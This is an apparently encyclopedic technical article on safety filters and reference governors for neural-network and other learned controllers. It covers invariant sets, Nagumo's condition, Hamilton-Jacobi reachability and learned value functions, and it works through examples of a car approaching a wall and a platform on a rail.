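# Reference governors and invariant sets as safety filters for learned controllers

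## What a safety filter does to a controller

A safety filter sits between a controller and the machine it drives. It passes on each command that leaves the machine able to stay within its limits, and changes or replaces any other. The controller may be a neural network, a large body of conventional software or a human pilot, and nobody can prove beforehand that it will never give a dangerous command. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) lists uses on aircraft, road vehicles, spacecraft, walking robots and robot arms.

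Many of the methods used in safety filters come from older control theory. An invariant set is a set of states that a suitably controlled system never leaves once inside, and nearly every filter works by keeping the system in such a set. A reference governor is a filter that changes the target the controller follows and leaves the controller itself unchanged. *Reference and Command Governors for Systems with Constraints* (Garone, Di Cairano and Kolmanovsky, 2016) reviews three decades of research on these governors.

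### The control loop and the learned controller

A car's cruise control is a feedback loop. The driver sets a target speed, called the reference. A sensor measures the actual speed, and the controller compares the two and computes an amount of throttle or braking, called the input or command. The actuators (the throttle motor and the brakes) turn that number into force. The sensor then measures the new speed, and the cycle repeats many times a second. The loop is stable if the speed settles at the target and returns there after a small disturbance such as a gust of wind.

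The state of a system is the set of numbers that, together with the future inputs, determines what it does next. For a car on a straight road, position and speed will do. Position alone will not, since a parked car and a speeding one can be at the same spot and have very different futures. A model is a rule for computing the next state from the present one. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write it as

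$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k),$$

where $k$ counts time steps, $x$ is the state, $u$ the input and $w$ a disturbance, which can also stand for the error in the model itself. A controller is then a second rule, $u_k = \pi(x_k, r_k)$, that computes an input from the state and the reference $r$. Machine-learning researchers call the same thing a policy.

In conventional design an engineer derives $\pi$ from a model of the machine, whereas a training program produces a learned controller's $\pi$ from data, usually by tuning the parameters of a neural network. In imitation learning the data are an expert's demonstrations. In reinforcement learning the program tries actions in a simulator or on the real machine, receives a numerical reward for each, and adjusts $\pi$ to get more reward. Neural-network controllers have become common in autonomous vehicles, robot arms and power systems, according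 to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on software for verifying them.

Verifying a controller means proving that the machine and controller together stay within the limits from every starting state in some region, including untested ones. Training doesn't prove this, because a high reward is only an average over the situations that came up. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes reinforcement learning as lacking safety guarantees both during learning and after deployment. Testing would take too long to show that failures are rare enough. In commercial aviation, Hobbs and colleagues note, the threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure is one in a billion flight hours (about 114,000 years).

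Proving mathematically that a learned controller behaves as required is possible but hard. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) reports that deciding whether a control loop is asymptotically stable, meaning that it settles, is NP-hard in general even when its network has a single neuron. Roughly, no known method can decide every case without computing time growing explosively with the size of the problem. Exact methods are difficult to scale to large state spaces and deeper networks, according to *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026). Network verifiers also let users express only a limited range of properties, according to *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026).

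None of this rules out a proof for a particular network. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* reports much better scaling in practice for the verifier it describes. But a proof covers only one set of weights, so it must be redone whenever the controller is retrained. This is a serious drawback for a controller whose main attraction is that it can keep learning.

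### A car driving at a wall

Suppose a car's only limit is that it must not touch a wall. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, the car is two feet from the wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It has not broken the limit, but it is certain to crash because no brakes can stop it in two feet.

The constraint set contains every state that breaks no limit at this moment. The safe set is smaller. It contains only states from which the car can still stop in time, so membership depends on both distance and speed. Stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, so a car going twice as fast needs four times the room. A car in the constraint set but outside the safe set has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer avoid a collision.

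The filter has to act at the edge of the safe set, the last moment when braking still works. If it watched only the limit, it would first react on impact. The set is safe because it is invariant. A car in the set that brakes fully never leaves it, so the set is forward invariant under full braking. It is also control invariant, a slightly weaker condition which requires that, from every state in the set, some input the actuators can deliver keeps the car inside.

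A safe set therefore depends on the machine's actuators and operating conditions, so a map of the road is not enough to determine it. If a car's braking force is halved, its stopping distance doubles and some states that were safe become unsafe. The safe set also depends on how the filter can respond. A filter that can only brake gently has a smaller safe set than one that can brake hard. The largest safe set any controller could achieve is the viability kernel, which is the largest control invariant set inside the constraint set.

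Finding some safe set is easy. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, point out that a robot among fixed obstacles can stay in one forever by standing still, though it then does no useful work. They also recall prototype self-driving cars that could not find a safe gap in moderate traffic and took the motorway exit instead. The set must be small enough for the safety guarantee to hold and large enough for the machine to do its job, and most of the work in building a filter is computing such a set.

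### Where the filter can act

Engineers can put a filter in front of the controller, where it changes the reference, or behind it, where it changes the command. A filter behind the controller can either correct the command or switch to a different controller.

A reference governor sits in front of the controller and adjusts the target it receives. If a car is told to drive to a point just short of a wall, an aggressive controller may build up too much speed to stop in time. The governor gives the controller a nearer target and moves that target forward as fast as the limits permit. Garone and Kolmanovsky (2021), in *Command Governors with Inexact Optimization and without Invariance*, describe it as a supervisor for the set-points sent by a human operator or a higher-level planner. The governor leaves the controller itself unchanged, which Garone and colleagues say attracts practitioners who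 have a well-tuned or certified controller and do not want to modify it. The control loop must already be stable, and the governor needs some way to predict how it will respond. Oveissi and Goel (2026), in *Constraint Enforcement via Reference Governor in Dynamic Mode Adaptive Control*, call a prediction model a central requirement of the method.

A safety filter corrects the primary controller's commands before they reach the actuators. The primary controller does the task but is not trusted to be safe. If it commands full throttle towards a wall, the filter looks for the permitted input closest to that command that keeps the car in the safe set. Far from the wall, this is full throttle. As the car gets closer, it becomes less throttle, then none, then braking. Hobbs and colleagues write that such filters intervene smoothly but require more computation and more mathematics, since the filter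 has to solve a small optimisation problem in every control cycle. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, warn that this problem can have no solution near the limits, so the filter needs a fallback for that case.

A switching filter hands control to a backup controller instead of searching for a nearby command. A monitor tracks the state and the proposed command, and decision logic makes the switch when the car is about to leave the safe set. The backup is simpler than the learned controller, and engineers have been able to check it. It doesn't have to be able to do the task, so for the car, braking to a halt is enough. The drawback is that switching is abrupt. A car that intervenes only by braking as hard as it can is unpleasant to ride in, and a system at the boundary of the safe set may flip back and forth between controllers, which wears out actuators. The monitor must also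 leave enough time for the changeover. Gao and colleagues call for a region from which the backup can demonstrably recover, allowance for sensing and switching delays, and a rule for when the primary controller gets control back.

A signal can be both a command from one control layer and a reference for the layer below. Gao and colleagues describe RMA, a learned walking policy for the four-legged A1 robot, which sends target joint positions 100 times a second to a conventional controller that moves the joints there. These positions are the policy's output and the conventional controller's reference, so a reference governor placed between the two filters the learned policy's commands.

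### The same idea under other names

Several research communities developed this arrangement separately. Hsu and colleagues complain that the terminology is fragmented and that researchers reinvent ideas from neighbouring fields. Researchers in control theory and robotics usually call the component a "safety filter", while those in reinforcement learning call it a "shield". The early paper *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) starts from rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, and computes a shield that keeps the learner from breaking them. A shield can correct an action after the learner has picked it or remove unsafe actions from the learner's options beforehand.

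Aerospace engineers call safety filtering run time assurance, and the Simplex architecture is the design that switches between a primary controller and a backup. Crenshaw (2008) traces Simplex to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". The primary controller is also called the advanced, nominal, baseline, complex or unverified controller, and the backup the recovery, reversionary, safety or verified controller. Some of these names differ in meaning. Hobbs and colleagues use "recovery" for a controller that handles the emergency and gives control back as soon as possible, and "reversionary" for one that takes over the remaining tasks, perhaps with worse performance.

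Reference governors fit awkwardly into this scheme. Hobbs and colleagues treat them as related to run time assurance but outside their definition of it, because a run time assurance mechanism acts between the primary controller and the machine, whereas a governor changes the controller's input. The distinction depends partly on what counts as the primary controller. If the untrusted component is a learned planner that issues references, as with the walking policy above, a governor acts on that component's output, as a run time assurance mechanism would.

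### What the guarantee depends on

In all these designs, the safety argument is meant to depend only on the limits, the model of the machine and the filter's own rule, not on the inside of the primary controller. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verification therefore does not get harder as that controller grows more complex, and nobody has to repeat it when the controller changes. Their most persuasive example is the Robotarium, a laboratory of small wheeled robots that outsiders can program remotely. Verifying the programs people send in would take far too long, so the operators treat each one as a black box and use a filter to correct its commands and prevent collisions.

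A reference governor's safety argument depends on the controller inside the loop, because the governor predicts the behaviour of the whole loop. Engineers can replace a learned planner above the governor without invalidating the argument, but if they replace the controller inside the loop, the prediction no longer applies and they must redo the governor's analysis.

A filter also does not make every controller acceptable to use. Hobbs and colleagues expect it to add to whatever confidence designers already have in the primary controller. They advise against using one where a simple, fully checked controller would do the job, because the filter adds cost and more parts that can fail. A filter also enforces only the limits that someone has specified. Gao and colleagues observe that a robot can respect every limit on force and speed and still carry a cup to the wrong place.

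Within that scope, the guarantee holds provided that the safe set is valid, the filter has sound information about the state, and nothing can bypass the filter.

Whether the safe set is valid depends largely on the model used to compute it. If engineers computed the car's stopping distance for dry asphalt and the road is icy, the filter will work as designed and brake too late. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* identifies the need for an approximate model of which actions are unsafe as the method's main downside, and argues that this need is unavoidable wherever the allowed actions depend on the surroundings. Engineers therefore still need knowledge about the system, but they have to answer a question about brakes and roads instead of one about a neural network, which they are much better at doing. In reply to critics who say that guarantees promise absolute safety, Hsu and colleagues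 make a similar point, that a guarantee only specifies the operating conditions under which a particular class of failure will not happen.

Sound information means measurements that are correct and recent enough. At 100 miles per hour a car covers about 45 metres a second, so a distance reading a tenth of a second old is wrong by about four and a half metres. Gao and colleagues therefore require fresh estimates of the state, with justified bounds on their error. Bad data can also make the filter itself dangerous. The designers of the F-16's automatic ground-collision system had to ensure that a failed navigation unit could not cause it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground.

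Complete mediation is the requirement that every command pass through the filter before it reaches an actuator. A second data connection to the motors violates it, as does a check placed too far upstream. Gao and colleagues give the example of RoboGuard, which checks the plans that a language model writes for a robot but offers no protection against interference with a policy that drives the robot without going through the planning step. Shared hardware can also create a route around the filter, because one fault in a processor, memory or power supply that the filter shares with the primary controller can disable both. The trusted base is all the hardware and software that must work for the guarantee to hold. It is nearly always larger than the filter's own code because it includes the sensors, the backup controller if there is one, and the computer they run on.

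## Writing down the limits and finding a set the system can be kept in

### Limits as inequalities

An engineer starts by turning each limit into a function of the state, $\varphi_i(x)$, that is zero or positive when the state respects the limit and negative when it does not. The constraint set contains the states at which all $M$ of these functions are non-negative:

$$C_A = \{x : \varphi_i(x) \ge 0,\ i = 1,\dots,M\}.$$

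Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a wingman flying in formation with a lead aircraft at the same altitude. The two must stay at least 30 metres apart. The state has eight numbers, a two-dimensional position and velocity for each aircraft, and the limit is

$$\sqrt{(x_L-x_W)^2+(y_L-y_W)^2}-30\ \ge\ 0.$$

The inequality contains only positions. A wingman 31 metres away satisfies it at any speed, including speeds at which the wingman can no longer turn away in time. Most limits also concern positions, angles or temperatures, which actuators change only indirectly and with a delay, so the constraint set is usually not invariant.

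### What happens at the boundary

Physical motion is continuous, so it is convenient to write the model as $\dot x = f(x,u)$, where $\dot x$ is the rate of change of the state. A set is forward invariant if the system, once inside, stays there under a given control law $u(x)$, so this property depends on both the machine and the controller. A set is control invariant if at least one permitted control law can keep the system there, which depends only on the machine and its actuators.

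If two sets are control invariant, so is their union, because a system that starts in either set can stay in it. The constraint set therefore contains a single largest control invariant set, called the viability kernel. From any state outside the kernel, every controller eventually breaks a limit.

Checking invariance straight from the definition would mean following infinitely many trajectories for ever. A theorem that Mitio Nagumo published in 1942 reduces the job to a check on the boundary. Suppose the candidate set is $\{x : h(x)\ge 0\}$. It is forward invariant under $u(x)$ exactly when

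$$\nabla h(x)\cdot f(x,u(x))\ \ge\ 0\quad\text{at every } x \text{ with } h(x)=0.$$

The left-hand side is the rate at which $h$ changes as the system moves. A trajectory can leave the set only by crossing the boundary, and it cannot cross if $h$ is not falling there. Inside the set, $h$ may fall at any rate. For control invariance, each boundary state needs at least one permitted input that satisfies the inequality.

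One of the theorem's technical conditions is that the gradient of $h$ must not vanish on the boundary. If we describe the set $x\le 0$ by the function $h(x)=-x^3$, whose gradient is zero at $x=0$, the inequality holds even for a system that moves steadily to the right and leaves the set.

### The safe set in front of a wall

Hobbs and colleagues work out the car and the wall in full. The wall is at $x_1=0$ and the car approaches from negative $x_1$ at speed $x_2$. Its acceleration $u$ can take any value from $-1$ to $1$, in scaled units:

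$$\dot x_1 = x_2,\qquad \dot x_2 = u,\qquad -x_1\ge 0.$$

Under full braking, $u=-1$, a car at speed $x_2$ stops after covering a distance $x_2^2/2$. It stops in time if $x_1 + x_2^2/2\le 0$. Multiplying by $-2$ gives the safe set $h(x)\ge 0$, with

$$h(x)=\begin{cases}-2x_1-x_2^2 & \text{if } x_2>0,\\ -x_1 & \text{if } x_2\le 0.\end{cases}$$

At $x_1=-1.75$ the highest safe speed is $\sqrt{3.5}$, about 1.87. A car moving at speed 2 there is still in the constraint set, but it hits the wall at about 0.71 even with full braking. No permitted input slows the car faster than full braking, so this safe set is the viability kernel.

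Nagumo's condition confirms this. On the curved part of the boundary, $h$ changes at the rate $-2x_2(1+u)$. Since $x_2$ is positive and $u$ is at least $-1$, this rate is never positive, and it is zero only for $u=-1$. So a car on the boundary has exactly one acceptable input, under which it follows the curve and comes to rest touching the wall. For the constraint set alone, the corresponding rate is $-x_2$, which doesn't depend on the input. This is why a filter that monitors only the distance acts too late.

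### Finding a set by algebra

Few machines are simple enough for such a formula. One general method uses a Lyapunov function $V$, a positive function of the state that decreases along every trajectory of a stable loop, as a pendulum's energy decreases with friction. Because $V$ never rises, a system that starts in the region $V(x)\le c$ stays there. The engineer picks $c$ small enough for the region to fit inside the constraint set.

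Hobbs and colleagues apply this to the same equations of motion with different limits: position and speed must both stay between $-1$ and $1$. The controller is $u=-x_1-x_2$, which acts like a spring with a damper, and the Lyapunov function is

$$V(x)=1.2x_1^2+0.2x_1x_2+1.1x_2^2.$$

Differentiating $V$ along the system's trajectories gives $\dot V=-0.2x_1^2-2x_2^2$, which is negative everywhere except at the origin. The region $V\le 1$ is an ellipse that reaches 0.92 in position and 0.96 in speed, so it fits within the limits on both. Near the edge of the ellipse, the controller commands accelerations of up to 1.27, which exceeds the actuator's limit of 1, but $V$ still decreases when the input is clipped to that limit.

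The drawback is that the ellipse covers only about 69% of the square of permitted states, whereas the viability kernel covers about 92%. For a linear loop, a quadratic $V$ is easy to find by solving a set of linear equations, but there is no general method for nonlinear systems.

Set recursion aims for the viability kernel itself. It works on a model with time steps, $x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k)$. The algorithm starts with the whole constraint set, removes every state from which no permitted input leads back into the set, and repeats this on what remains:

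$$\Omega_0=C_A,\qquad \Omega_{j+1}=\{x\in\Omega_j : f(x,u)\in\Omega_j \text{ for some permitted } u\}.$$

If a pass removes nothing, the remaining set is the viability kernel of that model. Suppose the car chooses a new acceleration once per time unit. Pass $j$ then removes the states with $x_1+jx_2-j^2/2>0$, from which the car would be past the wall $j$ steps later even under full braking. At $x_1=-1.75$, the first pass leaves speeds up to 2.25, the second leaves speeds up to 1.875, and later passes remove nothing more.

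The result is slightly above the true limit of 1.871 because the model represents the car only at whole time units. A car at 1.875 goes 0.008 past the wall between two checks and is back at the wall by the second. Hsu and colleagues warn that designers who reason in time steps must make sure the system is also safe between steps.

The recursion needs linear dynamics and a convex constraint set, as Hobbs and colleagues note, because the computer must represent every $\Omega_j$ exactly, usually as a shape with flat faces. The number of faces can grow at each pass. The recursion may also never finish, and in the car example it finishes only if the car has a top speed, since a faster car needs more steps to stop. If an engineer stops it early, the resulting set is too large and includes states from which the car can't be kept within its limits. Reference governors apply a similar recursion to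 a loop whose controller is already fixed, which yields the maximal output admissible set.

For polynomial dynamics, sum-of-squares optimisation can search automatically for a Lyapunov function or a similar certificate. Proving that a polynomial is never negative is hard in general, but a sum of squares, such as $0.2x_1^2+2x_2^2$ above, is obviously never negative. The optimiser therefore searches for a certificate whose conditions all take that form. Hobbs and colleagues rate the computation required as moderate to high. For polynomials of degree six, the main matrix in the problem has 10 rows for two state variables, 84 for six and 560 for thirteen. The method can miss a valid set because some non-negative polynomials are not sums of squares.

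### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and the cost of a grid

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability handles general nonlinear dynamics and aims for the largest safe set. Let $\ell(x)$ measure how far a state is from breaking a limit. The safety value function is the smallest margin that the system will have up to time $T$ if the best possible controller drives it:

$$V(x,t)=\sup_{u(\cdot)}\ \min_{s\in[t,T]}\ \ell(x(s)).$$

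Some controller can keep the system safe until $T$ where $V$ is positive, and none can where $V$ is negative. For the wall, with $\ell=-x_1$ and a long enough horizon, $V$ is $-x_1-x_2^2/2$ for an approaching car, which is half the function $h$ found earlier.

The value function satisfies

$$\min\Big\{\ell(x)-V,\ \ \partial_tV+\max_u \nabla V\cdot f(x,u)\Big\}=0,\qquad V(x,T)=\ell(x).$$

The first term is there because the worst future margin cannot be better than the present one. When the worst moment still lies ahead, the second term is zero, which means $V$ stays constant along the best trajectory. A solver starts from $\ell$ at time $T$ and steps backwards. The gradient of $V$ also gives the best input at every state, so the engineer gets a backup controller along with the set. If $V$ stops changing as the horizon grows, the guarantee no longer has a time limit. *Cooptimizing Safety and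 Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) uses only this converged function.

The standard solver stores $V$ at the points of a grid and has become very fast in low dimensions. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, solved a three-dimensional aircraft pursuit problem in 9 milliseconds and a four-dimensional one in 16 milliseconds on one workstation graphics card. Earlier work typically needed minutes to hours per case, so it had to compute the set in advance. Gould, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* that computing in advance assumes the system and its surroundings are already fully known, which was a weakness of the earlier work.

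Even with faster computation, grids become impractical as the number of state variables grows. The four-dimensional grid had 31 points along each axis, or about 920,000 points, and every further state variable multiplies that number by 31. A drone model with 13 state variables would need about $2.4\times10^{19}$ points, or roughly 100 million terabytes of memory. A computer a thousand times larger and faster could handle about two more dimensions. A coarser grid needs fewer points, but it blurs the boundary, where accuracy matters most. Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025), in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, put the practical limit at five or six dimensions.

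### Simulating a backup controller

The engineer can avoid computing the large set by picking a backup controller $u_b$ and a small region $C_b$ that is known to be invariant under it, such as the states in which a car stands still. During operation, the filter simulates the backup controller from the current state. The state counts as safe if the simulated path breaks no limit and reaches $C_b$ within a time $T$.

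The states that pass this test form an implicit safe set, which nobody has to write down. It is invariant under the backup because a system partway along a safe path still has the rest of that path ahead of it, and once in $C_b$ it stays there. Gurriet (2020), in *Applied Safety Critical Control*, shows that a stabilising backup law and a finite-horizon simulation are enough to run a filter, and demonstrates the approach on a Segway, an industrial robot arm, a quadrotor and a lower-body exoskeleton. Simulating 13 state variables means integrating 13 equations, so the number of dimensions is no longer an obstacle.

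Vehicles that cannot stop need another kind of safe region. Hobbs and colleagues mention circles in which a fixed-wing aircraft can loiter, and safe orbits for spacecraft. They caution that such a region often has no thickness, so the slightest disturbance takes the system out of it. The backup should then return the system to the region, or the engineer should find a thicker region around it.

The drawback is that a poorly chosen backup can make the safe set much smaller than it needs to be. In another of their examples, a vehicle moves at constant speed 1 with heading $x_2$ and must keep its distance $x_1$ from a wall non-negative. The backup always turns left as tightly as possible, in a circle of radius 1, which gives the safe set $x_1\ge 1+\sin x_2$. When the vehicle travels parallel to the wall with the wall on its left ($x_2=\pi/2$), it must therefore be at least 2 from the wall, the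 diameter of the circle. Turning right would be safe at any distance, but the set is computed only from the left turn.

Long simulations are also less reliable because errors in the model and the measurements add up along the path. Engineers can shorten the simulation by finding a larger $C_b$ in advance, which takes more work beforehand but leaves less to do during operation. The method copes well with change. If the machine's mass changes, for example, engineers update a number in the simulator instead of recomputing a set.

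### Learned value functions

Researchers have also replaced the grid with a neural network. In DeepReach, which Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin published in 2021, a network estimates $V$ from the state and time. Much of the recent work builds on this method. The training program picks random states and times, measures how much the estimate violates the Hamilton-Jacobi equation there (the residual), and adjusts the network to reduce it. It needs no correct answers to learn from. According to *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026), the memory and computation needed for training depend mainly on how complicated the value function is, not on the number of dimensions.

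A small residual does not guarantee a correct function, however. Feng and colleagues tried DeepReach on a drone that moves only up and down between a floor and a ceiling, a problem easy enough for a grid. It converged to a physically meaningless answer and greatly overestimated the safe set. They then added examples to the training: from sampled states, a program simulated many random input sequences and recorded the best margin any of them achieved. Their results, with the share of the state space that passed a statistical safety check, were:

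| System | State variables | DeepReach alone | With simulated examples | Training time with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical drone | 2, plus 1 parameter | 0% | 24.6% | 0.1 hours |
| Model racing car | 7 | 0% | 76.1% | 5.0 hours |
| Quadrotor | 13 | 71.3% | 93.7% | 3.0 hours |
| Publisher-subscriber benchmark | 40 | 38.2% | 97.1% | 2.8 hours |

The method recovered nearly all of the vertical drone's true safe set, which fills 26.2% of its state space. It took longer on the seven-dimensional car than on the 40-dimensional benchmark, an artificial system of one "publisher" variable and 39 "subscribers". This supports the view that complexity matters more than dimension.

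A grid solution provably approaches the true value function as the grid gets finer, but these learned methods have no such proof. A trained network would match the true value function only if the residual were zero everywhere, and in practice it never is. Feng and colleagues therefore test random states and shrink the set until, with very high confidence, at most one state in a thousand inside it is unsafe. This bound applies to states drawn uniformly from the whole set. In operation, however, an aggressive controller repeatedly pushes the system to the boundary, so errors there matter far more than their share of the volume suggests.

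*Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found this problem when it checked the boundary on 100 two-dimensional slices through the 40-dimensional benchmark, whose true boundary can be worked out. The method of Feng and colleagues scored best by volume, and only 0.25% of the states it labelled safe led to failure. Yet its boundary had the wrong number of curves on 72% of the slices, and it had no boundary at all on 9%. Lee and colleagues' method got the number of curves wrong on 27% of the slices and always drew a boundary, but 3% of the states it labelled safe led to failure. This check isn't possible for the 13-dimensional quadrotor because nobody has a reference solution for it.

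One problem is that ordinary training penalises overestimating the value as much as underestimating it, although only overestimates label unsafe states as safe. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) changed the penalty in *ConDR* so that training pushes the network's estimate slightly below the true value. They prove that the exact solution of their modified equation never labels an unsafe state as safe, and that it lies below the true value by at most a chosen margin times the remaining time. The trained network only approximates that solution, so the theorem does not cover it.

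Even so, in a six-dimensional pursuit between two aircraft, the change cut the rate at which unsafe states passed as safe from 1.2% with DeepReach to 0.06%. Givens and colleagues then used the networks as filters, starting from states that an exact computation had shown to be safe, so a perfect filter would have prevented every collision. Against a learned pursuer, 16% of the unfiltered runs ended in a collision, compared with 9.8% under DeepReach and 7.8% under the new method.

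Proof is still possible for small networks. In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) trained value functions with two layers of 32 units for systems with two to six state variables. A verifier then checked exhaustively that every state in the learned set respects the limits and that one step under a fixed backup controller leads back into the set. The certified share of the states that the backup can keep safe ranged from 45% for a pole balanced on a cart to 97% for a pendulum. Training and proof together took between two and 33 minutes on average. The proof applies to a neural-network model of the machine's behaviour, so it holds for the machine only if that model is exact within the certified set. It also covers no more state variables than a grid can handle.

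Larger dimension counts in this literature need careful interpretation. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) reports a learned filter with more than 16,000 input dimensions that worked on a physical model car. Those dimensions are sensor readings rather than state variables. A successful drive is evidence that the filter works on the tracks tested, but it does not prove that the filter works in every state.

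### Limits that nobody wrote down

All of these methods start from a given constraint set, and none can detect a missing limit. The wall example has no limit on reversing speed. When the car is moving away from the wall, the safe set requires only $x_1\le 0$, so it includes states where the car is reversing at any speed. Under constant full braking, $u=-1$, the car stops and then accelerates backwards forever without leaving the safe set.

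Suppose there is a second wall at $x_1=-5$. A car at $-1.75$ reversing at speed 3 has 3.25 units of room and needs 4.5 to stop. Nagumo's condition holds, the set is the viability kernel of the stated problem, and the filter works as designed, but the car crashes. Testing the filter against its specification would not reveal the fault, because the specification omits the second wall.

Adding the missing limit, $x_1+5\ge 0$, lowers the highest safe reversing speed at that point to $\sqrt{6.5}$, about 2.55. Here the engineer can take the intersection of the two safe sets, because braking to a stop avoids both walls. This does not work in general, because one obstacle may require a vehicle to steer left at the same moment that another requires it to steer right. A state that is safe with respect to each obstacle alone is then unsafe with respect to both, so the engineer generally has to recompute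 the safe set after adding a limit.

The missing item can also be a state variable. Hobbs and colleagues describe a spacecraft that must keep a minimum distance from another. They include its remaining fuel in the state and require that it not run out. Otherwise, a controller that keeps its distance by firing its thrusters continuously would appear safe forever. Because fuel is limited, the engineer has to look for states that remain safe with the engines off, such as closed elliptical paths around the other spacecraft that never come closer than the minimum distance.

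## Enforcing limits by changing the reference

A reference governor controls only the target that a feedback loop follows, so it needs a set of safe combinations of state and target, not just a set of safe states. The same distant target can be safe when the system is already moving towards it but require too much force when the system is at rest.

Suppose a controller moves a platform along a rail. In each time step it closes half the distance between the platform's position $x$ and the target $v$:

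$$x(t+1)=x(t)+u(t),\qquad u(t)=0.5\,(v(t)-x(t)).$$

The motor can shift the platform by at most 0.1 per step, so $|u|\le 0.1$ and therefore $|v-x|\le 0.2$. The platform is at 0 and an operator asks for $r=0.5$. If the controller receives this reference directly, it commands a move of 0.25, two and a half times the limit. A governor instead sends the controller a target $v$ and raises $v$ to $r$ over several steps.

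### Which targets are safe from which states

For linear systems, Garone and colleagues describe the whole loop, machine and controller together, as

$$x(t+1)=Ax(t)+Bv(t),\qquad y(t)=Cx(t)+Dv(t),\qquad y(t)\in Y.$$

The output $y$ contains every quantity that has a limit, and $Y$ is the set of permitted values. The model includes the controller, so $y$ can include the actuator command. For the platform, $A$ and $B$ are both 0.5, $y$ is the motor command $u$, and $Y$ is the interval from $-0.1$ to $0.1$.

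If the governor holds $v$ constant from now on, the output $k$ steps ahead will be

$$\hat y(k\,|\,v,x)=CA^kx+C(I-A)^{-1}(I-A^k)Bv+Dv.$$

The first term is the effect of the present state, which fades because the loop is stable. The other two approach the steady output for that target. The maximal output admissible set contains every pair of target and state for which this prediction never breaks a limit:

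$$O_\infty=\{(v,x):\hat y(k\,|\,v,x)\in Y\ \text{for all } k\ge 0\}.$$

When the platform's target is constant, the gap $v-x$ and the command both halve at every step. If the first command is within the limit, all later ones are too, so $O_\infty$ is the set of pairs with $|v-x|\le 0.2$.

One check is usually not enough, and sometimes no finite number of checks is. Suppose the platform must also stay at or below 0.4. Starting from 0, it will be at $v(1-2^{-k})$ after $k$ steps, so the check at step $k$ allows targets up to $0.4/(1-2^{-k})$. For the first four steps, these limits are about 0.8, 0.53, 0.46 and 0.43. Each check rules out some targets that all the earlier ones allowed, and the limits approach the true bound of 0.4 without reaching it at any finite step.

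The usual remedy is to require that the steady output for the target lie inside the limits with a small margin $\epsilon$, that is, in $(1-\epsilon)Y$. Since the loop is stable, its output converges to that steady value. After some number of steps $k^*$, the remaining deviation is smaller than the margin and no later check can fail. The resulting set $\tilde O_\infty$ is slightly smaller, but it needs only the checks for steps 0 to $k^*$ and the one on the steady output. The proof requires $Y$ to be bounded and every part of the state to affect the limited outputs eventually.

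*CPU- and GPU-Based Parallelization of the Robust Reference Governor* (Ossareh, Shayne and Chevalier, 2025) explains that a smaller margin generally means a larger $k^*$. The designer therefore balances computing time against caution. When the limits are linear, $\tilde O_\infty$ is a finite list of inequalities $H_xx+H_vv\le s$, which an engineer can compute in advance and store.

### Moving the target as far as the limits allow

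At each step the scalar reference governor moves the target from its last value towards the desired one:

$$v(t)=v(t-1)+\kappa(t)\,\big(r(t)-v(t-1)\big).$$

The reference governor picks the largest $\kappa$ between 0 and 1 for which the pair $(v(t),x(t))$ lies in $\tilde O_\infty$. With $\kappa=1$ it passes the requested reference through unchanged, and with $\kappa=0$ it keeps the previously applied reference.

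Finding $\kappa$ takes no search when the set is a list of linear inequalities. Each inequality $j$ whose left-hand side grows as $v$ moves towards $r$ gives an upper bound,

$$\kappa\le\frac{s_j-h_{x,j}^{T}x(t)-h_{v,j}^{T}v(t-1)}{h_{v,j}^{T}\,(r(t)-v(t-1))},$$

and the governor takes the smallest of these bounds, or 1 if they all exceed it. For the platform without the position limit, the relevant inequality is $v-x\le 0.2$:

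| Step | Position $x$ | Last target | $\kappa$ | New target $v$ | Command $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1/3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1/2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The motor runs exactly at its limit for four steps. From step 3 the target equals the operator's request, and the governor has no further effect. With the position limit of 0.4 and a margin of 1%, the target would instead go to 0.2, then 0.3, then 0.396, and stay at 0.396.

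Engineers have long used a low-pass filter, which is simpler than a governor, to smooth every change in the reference for the same purpose. The filter has to be slow enough for the largest change, so it also delays small, harmless ones. The governor uses the measured state and changes the reference only when the system might otherwise exceed a limit.

### Why the last target is always allowed

If the pair $(v,x(t))$ is admissible, holding $v$ keeps the output within its limits now and at every later step. After one step with $v$ held, the loop is still on the same predicted path, so the output remains within its limits from then on. The condition on the steady output still holds because it depends only on $v$. The pair $(v,x(t+1))$ is therefore admissible too.

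The governor can therefore always choose $\kappa=0$. If the problem has a solution at the first step, it has one at every later step, a property control engineers call recursive feasibility. The scalar governor needs a known admissible target to start from, and a machine at rest normally has one, namely the target it is resting at.

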